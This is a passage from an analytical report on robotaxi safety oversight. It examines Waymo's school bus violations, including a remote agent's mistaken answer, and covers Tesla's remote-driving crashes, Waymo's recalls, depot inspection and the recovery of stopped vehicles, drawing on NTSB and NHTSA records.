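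Koopman answers that a pedestrian thrown into the next lane is quite foreseeable, and that developers' sense of what is realistic should not replace methodical safety analysis. Analysts could have considered what happens if the ADS pulls over when a person it has lost track of is under the car, without having to predict the Nissan's involvement.

Events that are rare per mile also become more frequent as a fleet drives more miles. One crash cannot establish a rate, but if a fleet drove 4 million miles a week, as Waymo did in February 2026, an event that occurred once every five million miles would happen about every nine days.

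## Federal investigations of Waymo: a wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children. Unlike the Cruise car, which moved before anyone could advise it, the Waymo car waited for advice from a remote assistance agent. The agent answered a question incorrectly, and the car acted on the answer and drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt.

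In March, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate, published the sequence of events in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined a cause. They are still unusually useful because they include the exact question and answer, and what the car did next.

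### The event on East Oltorf Street

East Oltorf Street is an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction, a left-turn lane and a 35 mph limit. At about 7:55 am, in clear daylight, a westbound bus stopped in the right lane to pick up students. It was flashing its red lights and had extended two stop arms, which are hinged stop signs on the driver's side.

An empty Waymo car was coming the other way in the left through lane. NTSB investigators used video evidence to establish what happened:

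1. The Waymo car stopped for the bus before any other vehicle did.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The ADS sent a request to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus in the eastbound lane to the Waymo car's right.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus, and the car behind it did the same.

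The NTSB gives no times for these steps, and the request may have gone out before all three westbound cars had passed. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that the passing cars prompted the request, but the NTSB does not say this.

According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026), the Austin school district announced the violation on 14 January as further evidence that Waymo's software update and recall had not worked. The agent's role became public only seven weeks later, because the district's cameras can record a passing car but not a remote assistance session. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) then attributed the violation to human error. Neither software failure nor human error alone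 describes the event, because the software asked the agent a question and accepted the wrong answer.

| Part of the control loop | Established | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| The car's first decision | It stopped without help | Whether the ADS had detected the red lights and stop arms |
| The question | Its exact words | Why the ADS sent it, and which answers the agent could choose |
| The agent's view | The agent was in Novi | The video quality, and whether the agent rewound it |
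| The answer | "No" | How long the agent had, and how Waymo had trained the agent for this question |
| The car's second decision | It drove on with the stop arms still extended | How much weight the ADS gave the answer, and what its sensors detected on the way past |

### How a safe stop became a violation

The car had correctly stopped when it requested help. It would not have committed a violation if no agent had answered and it had stayed where it was. Human support made a safe situation worse in this session, but the NTSB's account doesn't show how often it prevents violations in others.

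The question combined two facts, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that its signals were off, or that the agent could not see any signals. The question also left out the possibility that the car might drive on. An agent who thinks the task is to label an object may be less careful than one who knows the answer could send a car past children.

The agent may have had a poor view. The three westbound cars passed between the Waymo car and the bus, so they could have briefly hidden the stop arms from the Waymo car's cameras. The next car passed on the other side and would not have blocked the view. Flashing lights are also dark for part of each cycle, so choppy video can miss the flashes. Rewinding the video might have solved both problems.

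Four cars had passed the bus before the agent answered. This was weak evidence that the bus was not loading children, since Austin's school district now records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, according to Ekbatani. The driver behind the Waymo car may have mistakenly taken its departure as a sign that the road was open.

Waymo has long maintained that its cars do not rely solely on an agent's input and keep using other information after an answer arrives. On East Oltorf Street, that information should have included two stop arms getting closer. There are at least three possible reasons why the car did not stop again:

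- The ADS detected the stop arms but gave the agent's answer more weight. Waymo would then need to change how the software handles a conflict between the two.
- The ADS never detected the stop arms, even at close range. Waymo would then need to improve detection.
- The answer led the ADS to stop treating the vehicle as a school bus, so the stop arms no longer mattered to its plan. Waymo would then need to limit what a single answer can change.

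Senator Edward J. Markey's office cites the event as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The criticism is fair when the advice is a factual answer, but the event does not show how well Waymo's cars reject advice to follow a bad path.

### Testing the proposed causes

Markey's office also asked whether the agent had a US driver's license and whether high latency had left the agent with outdated information. The agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain this case. The agent very probably had a US license, since the office's complaint about Waymo's license policy concerns its agents abroad. The question the agent answered wrongly was also about what the agent could see, not about traffic law.

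There is no evidence that latency caused the error, and ordinary latency is an unlikely explanation. Waymo's median delay from its US centers is 150 milliseconds. Delayed video could have misled the agent only if it showed the bus before its signals came on, but the car had already stopped for the bus and other cars had gone by. A video feed that froze for many seconds could have caused the error, but the NTSB has not reported such a connection failure.

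Haste is a more plausible explanation, though also unproven. Waymo measures its agents' handling time and correctness, so an agent may feel pressure to answer quickly. Habit could also have contributed. If most of these questions concern parked buses or other large yellow vehicles, "No" is usually right, and an agent may start giving that answer without looking closely. Waymo could check this by comparing how often agents wrongly answer "No" with how often they wrongly answer "Yes".

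Waymo's December 2025 recall addressed a different fault, in which the ADS itself decided that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and moved off, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The corrected software included other changes to how cars behave around school buses, but Waymo has not made clear whether the question to agents was one of them. If so, the update that fixed this fault may have introduced another cause of violations.

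### What could have kept the car stopped

Waymo could require two agents to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. Suppose each agent wrongly answers "No" once in 100 cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong only once in 10,000 cases. But if half of the errors came from a shared cause, such as unclear video or a confusing question, both would be wrong about once in 200 cases, so the second agent would prevent only about half of the errors.

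A second confirmation also takes more of the agents' time. Waymo told the CPUC that during the San Francisco power cut, its cars waited for confirmations while the queue grew. Waiting does less harm at a loading school bus, because the car has to stay stopped anyway.

If the ADS did not ask the remote agent, it would make the decision itself. That would have prevented this error if the ADS had stayed stopped. But the violations that led to the recall occurred when the ADS made the decision itself, so removing the agent is not enough without a safe rule for uncertain cases.

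The simplest rule is for the car to stay stopped until the bus moves or its signals are clearly off. This would have prevented the Austin violation regardless of the agent's answer, provided the software could not mistake active signals for inactive ones. However, a car could then wait indefinitely behind a broken-down bus.

A stopped car can also be dangerous. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car making a U-turn near a mass shooting in Austin stopped across the road and blocked an ambulance, which looked for another route. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo, then drove the car into a garage. Waymo said the episode lasted less than three minutes, and police reported no serious consequences.

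A better rule would keep the car stopped by default but let an agent release it after confirming that the red lights are off and the stop arms are folded. An answer of "cannot tell" would keep the car in place, and the ADS would cancel the release if it detected an extended arm. An agent could still be wrong, but a vague "No" would no longer release the car.

Managers could also have kept the car away from the bus. In November 2025 the district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, and the January violation happened within those morning hours. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, also suggests putting safety drivers in the cars or using online bus-tracking data to avoid school buses. Such measures reduce how often a car or an agent has to make this decision.

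### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, eleven days after the Austin event, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car had just dropped off a passenger and was empty. It was traveling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

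The girl got out of the last of five vehicles waiting in the opposite lane and ran across the road between her vehicle and a large SUV in front of it. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries. Waymo says the car had slowed to less than 6 mph before hitting her, as Shepardson reports.

The NTSB does not describe any remote assistance before the impact, and an agent could not have helped in the time available. But the crash is relevant to the school bus event, because Waymo notes in its recall report that a car passing a stopped school bus can still detect and avoid people. The Santa Monica car detected the girl and braked hard but still hit her, and a child could step out from in front of a bus just as suddenly.

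An agent in Novi called 911 after the collision and later gave the car directions to move to the curb, where it stayed until police arrived. In Cruise's case, investigators' published work contains no sign that the company called emergency services.

The car apparently stayed in its lane until the agent directed it to move. Waiting is safer than pulling over immediately, as the Cruise car did. But it differs from Waymo's general description of its design, in which the ADS pulls over after a collision whether or not anyone confirms the crash. Waymo may make an exception when a car hits a pedestrian. The NTSB has not explained the difference or reported what the agent checked before moving the car. The girl had already walked away, so the case does not show whether this procedure would protect someone trapped underneath.

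### Other crashes involving remote staff

Tesla has reported three crashes in which a remote driver was moving the car. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) gives these details:

| Date and city | Why the car needed help | What it hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The ADS would not move forward | A metal fence, after climbing a curb | 8 mph |
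| January 2026, Austin | A safety monitor asked for help with navigation | A temporary construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The car had stopped on a dead-end road | A hidden tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |

The two Austin cars had a safety monitor on board but no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. All three crashes happened below Tesla's 10 mph limit for remote driving. The limit reduces the force of a collision but does not improve the remote driver's view of a fence or a stump.

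Crash reports omit remote interventions that went well, which is why, as Electrek notes, every intervention in them ended in a collision. Tesla does not publish the number of interventions, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate. The reports do show that remote drivers can crash a car at low speed, even with another person on board.

Tesla withheld its descriptions of the two Austin crashes until May 2026. Of its 22 reports, only the one from Houston lists the driver type as a remote operator, so searching the federal data by driver type alone would miss the Austin crashes.

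Waymo appears to have reported the January 2024 red-light incident in San Francisco, which Koopman attributes to a remote agent's wrong command. In Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, neither the moped nor its rider touched the car, so the event would not count toward Waymo's published crash rates.

### What the two agencies can find out

The NTSB can study a single session closely, including the agent's screen, training and working conditions, and then issue recommendations to Waymo, regulators and others. Koopman expects its final report on the school bus events to take 12 to 24 months, so it would appear in 2027 or early 2028. The recommendations will not be binding, and he points out that NHTSA has failed to respond satisfactorily to several earlier ones on automated vehicles.

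NHTSA, which can demand records and seek a recall, had begun asking about remote assistance before the January event. On 3 December 2025, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked Waymo how the ADS or an agent decides that a car may proceed despite a stopped school bus. It also requested video of any remote assistance during violations, an account of how Waymo changes the agents' interface, and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped bus. The answers were due on 20 January, eight days after the Novi agent's mistake.

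With the number of encounters, NHTSA could calculate how often Waymo's cars break the law at school buses. To calculate how often agents give wrong answers, it would also need to know how many times cars sent agents a question about a school bus and the correct answer in each case. NHTSA cannot calculate that rate by investigating a few selected events.

NHTSA is examining whether the car in Santa Monica was cautious enough near the school and how Waymo responded after the impact, according to the *ODI Resume* (2026). It also asked Waymo about the location and latency of any remote assistance, which it had not done in its December request. The public version of Waymo's reply includes those questions but not the answers, so NHTSA may know much more about the agent's role than the public does.

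In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into why Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the recall, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The NTSB has described an agent's answer in only one of those violations. NHTSA could establish how many of the others followed a wrong answer from an agent and how many happened without an agent's input.

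## Recall and depot records: control of the fleet between trips

Between trips, a company controls its fleet by changing the software in every car, barring cars from certain roads, and deciding at the depot whether a car is fit to go out. Waymo's recall filings give dates and causes for the software changes and road restrictions, but there is very little public record of depot work. Waymo reported that by 17 November 2025 it had repaired a software fault that made its cars drive past stopped school buses. Eight weeks later, a remote agent's mistaken answer led a car in Austin to drive past another stopped school bus.

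### From an incident to a repair

The school bus fault began with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the ADS predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the ADS sometimes classified the car as blocking a bus that had stopped for children, and drove on to clear the way. The feature had not caused this behavior before, so testing the prediction method alone might not have revealed it.

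According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the repair went as follows:

1. Waymo noticed an incident. On 22 September, its monitoring picked up a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had folded its stop arm.
2. Engineers found a cause. In October they examined a rise in such events and traced it to the August release.
3. They wrote a change and tested it. The filing mentions "successful validation" but does not describe the tests.
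4. Waymo released the change. Its Field Safety Committee decided on 30 October not to wait for the next scheduled release, and the new software reached the cars in stages from 5 to 17 November.
5. The company judged the effect. It believed that its cars now handled stopped school buses better than human drivers do, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

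The process took 56 days from the first known event. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from that period.

NHTSA opened its inquiry on 17 October because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). None of the cars had hit anyone, so crash-reporting rules would not have alerted the agency. NHTSA estimated that 2,000 vehicles had the software, but Waymo later recalled 3,067.

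Releasing software in stages limits the harm from a bad release, but the company also learns less before the release reaches every car. Suppose a fault appears once every million miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would encounter it about four times a week. If only 5% of the cars ran the new release, they would drive 200,000 miles a week and have an 18% chance of encountering the fault at least once in that time. The August release reached most of Waymo's fleet in mid-September, and the first known school bus event came about a week later.

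### Restricting where cars drive

A company can keep its cars off a road before anyone knows why they fail there. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. The ADS detected water that it might not be able to cross, but it slowed down and kept going. That same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

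Waymo filed the flood recall on 6 May without a final repair, and NHTSA told it to submit an amended report describing one. The ADS had already detected the danger but responded too weakly, so better water detection alone would not have prevented the event. Waymo did not state in the filing whether the car requested help from an agent.

The table compares five recalls. Details of the two November 2026 recalls come from *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

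| Fault | Vehicles | Earliest event listed | Restriction on driving | Software repair complete | Recall filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | None in the filing | 17 November 2025 | 10 December 2025 |
| Entering floodwater | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | Not at the time of filing | 6 May 2026 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | April, then 19 May 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 17 June 2026 |
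| Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | October 2026 | November 2026 | Not by 30 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 |
| Moving off despite an officer's signal | 4,488 | Not given | None reported | 6 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 |

Restrictions have drawbacks too. Riders lose part of the service, and a car that avoids the freeway drives on streets with more intersections and pedestrians. A restriction also works only where managers know about the danger. They can close a planned construction zone on the map, but not one that a road crew set up an hour ago without telling anyone.

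A recall often records a repair that the company has already made. Waymo filed the school bus recall 23 days after updating the last car. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles with software older than a November 2024 release, but Waymo did not file it until May 2025. Filing still commits the company to a stated cause and remedy, which NHTSA can later check.

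### School buses after the repair

Axios reports that the Austin school district told NHTSA about five more violations in November. The Washington Times (2025) reports that at least three came after Waymo had finished the update, so others may have happened during the rollout.

Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during school bus hours, whether it had a software fix, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo kept driving during those hours. It answered the other two questions by filing a recall in December, which made no further changes to the cars.

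The NTSB describes one violation on 12 January 2026, which involved the agent's mistaken answer, and another on 14 January, which involved a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports a further violation on 25 March.

NHTSA's November 2026 inquiry is a recall query, which examines whether a recall's remedy worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles. According to Claims Journal, the agency found that most of the school bus incidents it identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the agency has not made the total number of incidents public.

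This shows that the repair did not stop the violations, though it may have reduced them. The fault was active for about eight weeks before the repair was complete, and roughly 24 school weeks followed before the summer. If violations had continued at the same weekly rate, 75% of them would have come after the repair. If the repair had halved the rate, the share would still be 60%. To judge the repair, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered before and after it, and requested those numbers in December 2025.

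Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires*). This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation does not always lead to a citation; the first known one, in September 2025, did not.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, a car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone, and the same thing happened five more times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve awareness of closures and the response to them, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

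On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off a closed lane. Waymo said the ADS had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognize the construction zone. The first fault calls for changing the ADS's priorities, and the second for better detection of construction zones.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on 8 June to issue a recall. It designed the new software to recognize construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow the car when it might be in one. In an amended filing on 2 July, Waymo told NHTSA that the return to freeways began on 25 June. Popa reports that freeway rides resumed in late July, so the cars may have driven on freeways without paying passengers for the month in between.

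Rivers reports that eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. According to the recall filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), Waymo updated the software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars entered lanes marked as closed with cones.

California's order took effect on 11 November. The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones despite corrections made after the events of 18 May. The order bars driverless testing as well as rides. According to Popa, it will stay in place until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

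*What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. How much testing it needs depends on the error rate the DMV will accept. To show with 95% confidence that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would have to take them past about 3,000 closures without entering any. The closures should be different, because a car that handles one set of cones correctly will probably handle the same set correctly again.

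On 19 November, Waymo filed the recall for closed freeway lanes. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and its interim remedy is to keep them off freeways.

### A police officer hidden from view

The other November recall followed a collision. Claims Journal reports that a Waymo car obeyed an officer directing traffic, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall.

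In STPA terms, this is a command that stopped too soon, like the school bus fault that Waymo repaired in 2025. In both cases, the car responded correctly at first and then moved before it was safe. A car should keep obeying an officer's signal to stop when a truck hides the officer, just as it should keep track of a pedestrian who has passed out of view. A car that does this may wait for an officer who has left, which is one situation where a remote agent could help.

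### Why the repairs did not last

Waymo seems to have found a real cause of the school bus incidents, but not the only one. The January car in Austin drove on after an agent answered its query, not because its software had determined that it was blocking the bus. An engineer who starts from a rise in similar events may fix only the most common cause. An analyst using STPA would instead look for every way the unsafe action, a car leaving while the stop arm is out, could happen.

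Weak testing probably contributed too. Testing the new prediction software on scenarios with stopped school buses might have caught the August fault before release. Waymo has not published its test scenarios, so outsiders cannot tell whether it left such cases out or ran them and missed the problem.

Waymo attributes the closed-lane recall to "unusual circumstances", according to Claims Journal. That is a plausible explanation for the first entries in April, but less so for those in the fall. Cones often close freeway lanes, and Waymo already had recordings of 13 entries from April and May that it could use to test each new release. The fall closures may have looked different from those in the spring. If so, the cause Waymo named in June was too narrow, or its tests covered too few layouts.

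The dates also suggest slow feedback. Of the 13 spring entries, five happened on one day, seven on another and one on a third. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same cones, whereas human drivers vary more. A fleet manager could prevent many of the later entries by closing a stretch of freeway to the fleet as soon as the first car enters a construction zone. But a car that has not recognized a construction zone cannot report that it is in one, so the manager needs to hear from an agent, a passenger or the highway patrol.

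The recall filing for the spring events gives no times within each day, so it is unclear how long Waymo had to react. It shows that the Field Safety Committee met the day after the seven Bay Area entries. The committee quickly restricted the whole freeway service, but a warning to the next car has to go out within minutes.

It is also hard to tell how much the June software helped. The spring recall lists 13 entries over 38 days, and the November recall lists 11 over 40 days. Waymo had more cars by then, and Rivers lists no entries between the return of freeway rides in late July and 1 October. A proper comparison would require knowing how many closures the cars passed in each period.

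### Waymo's case for fast repair

Waymo can install a repair in every car it owns within two weeks. The school bus update took 12 days from the first car to the last, and the construction-zone software took 13. An ordinary carmaker has to write to owners and wait for them to bring in their cars. Waymo notes in its filings that it has nobody to notify, because it owns every affected vehicle.

If Waymo finds the right correction, every car gets it, and the company can keep it in every later release. By contrast, when one human driver learns not to pass a school bus, thousands of others go on doing it. In a statement that Wilkins reproduces, Waymo calls its November recalls "standard steps" in a process of validating and refining its technology.

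The argument is strong when Waymo has identified the right cause, but an update that introduces a new fault spreads just as quickly as one that fixes a problem. Prompt repair matters less if the company has to repair the same behavior again a few months later. Pressure to act quickly can also shorten testing. The recall filings don't show how long Waymo tested any of these updates.

Waymo also points out that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries, but 11 entries are too few to show that the risk was low. Even if each entry had carried a 10% chance of a collision, there would have been a 31% chance of no collisions in all 11.

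Waymo's low overall crash rates are much better evidence, but they cannot settle the DMV's narrower question. A fleet can have fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall and still be dangerous to road crews, and Waymo's rates reflect little driving through freeway construction zones.

### Remote assistance in the recall filings

In its amended filing on freeway construction zones, dated 2 July, Waymo told NHTSA that it had made operational changes to "enable more Remote Assistance capability" when a car enters such a zone. The first version, dated 17 June, did not mention remote assistance. Waymo's filings for the school bus and flood recalls do not mention it either.

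The filing does not explain what agents can now do. It suggests that Waymo saw a need for more human help once a car was among the cones, where continuing and stopping can both be dangerous. But an agent is unlikely to act in time if the car keeps its speed, because at 65 mph it would travel about 300 metres during the 10-second response time used in the earlier example. The agent's usefulness therefore depends on the accompanying software change, which slows a car that may be in a construction zone.

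The car also has to recognize that it needs help. Press reports on the November recalls do not mention whether agents were connected to any of the 11 cars, or whether the added capability got any of them out sooner.

Recalls, like Cruise's in 2023, cover vehicles, not control rooms, so Waymo could have changed its agents' training or screens after these events without including those changes in a recall. An update that changes when a car requests help, as Waymo's did after the San Francisco power cut, also changes the agents' work, even if their screens stay the same.

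### Depots

Cars in a fleet may all run the same software, but each has its own brakes, tires and sensors. Depot staff are the last people to examine these parts before a driverless trip. Little is public about how Waymo or its competitors inspect their cars, beyond job titles, general descriptions and a few accounts by workers.

In the fleet Ma and colleagues modeled, the ADS developer sets limits on driverless operation, such as an area or a maximum speed, and the fleet operator makes sure every car keeps to them. The operator can add stricter limits. Before releasing a car, staff would therefore need to know which limits apply to it as well as whether it is mechanically sound.

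Calibration gives the software the exact direction in which each sensor points. If a repair leaves a camera turned by one degree, the software may misplace an object 50 metres away sideways by almost 90 centimetres. A pedestrian in the road could then appear to be on the curb. The ADS may detect the mismatch by comparing the camera with its other sensors, but a depot check should catch the error before a trip begins.

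If a depot misses mud on a camera lens during cleaning, it weakens both the ADS and remote assistance, because they depend on the same cameras. The mud can cause the car to request help and also make it harder for the remote agent to answer.

A mistake by one mechanic usually affects a single car, but a faulty calibration tool or a bad checklist could affect every car that passes through the depot. Because those errors would be concentrated at one site, a company might find them by comparing how often cars from different depots report sensor faults or request help.

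Public records do not show how often robotaxis are inspected, how much sensor error a company accepts, or how many cars fail their checks. None of the Waymo recall filings discussed here traces an event to depot work, nor do the published investigations of the Cruise crash and the Austin school bus event. The lack of such findings is only weak evidence that depots work well, because recalls concern faults shared by many vehicles, and an investigator may have no reason to examine a car's maintenance if the car's behavior can be explained by its software.

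In its December 2025 request to Waymo, NHTSA asked whether the car in each school bus incident, or any of its systems, had been working in a degraded state. It also asked whether Waymo had grounded the car afterward and what the company had done to return it to service. The answers could show whether cars go back on the road after an incident with only a software check.

### Recovering a stopped car

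People had to retrieve the car in at most 63 of the long stops Waymo logged during the San Francisco power cut. Even that number can keep field crews busy when the stops happen close together, and the crews have to get through the traffic that the stopped cars are blocking.

Field recovery can also fail, as it did after the fireworks on 4 July 2026. Some cars had run out of charge, so a person at the wheel could not simply have driven them away. If the manual controls also failed, as the mayor's letter suggested, officers at the scene may have had no way to move a car.

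Firefighters moved a Waymo car during the power cut, and a police officer moved one after the shooting in Austin. These cases show that people outside the company can recover a car, but not how long it usually takes or how often they fail.

Manual recovery can be dangerous because field staff may have to walk to a car in a live traffic lane, then pull away from a standstill among faster vehicles. Waymo's published crash rates cover driverless miles, so they would exclude crashes that happen while an employee is driving. A company could report these crashes separately, along with injuries to its field staff.

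California's DMV now requires reports on immobilized vehicles. If these reports include when each car stopped, when a crew arrived and when the road was clear, the department could compare recovery times across companies and neighborhoods.
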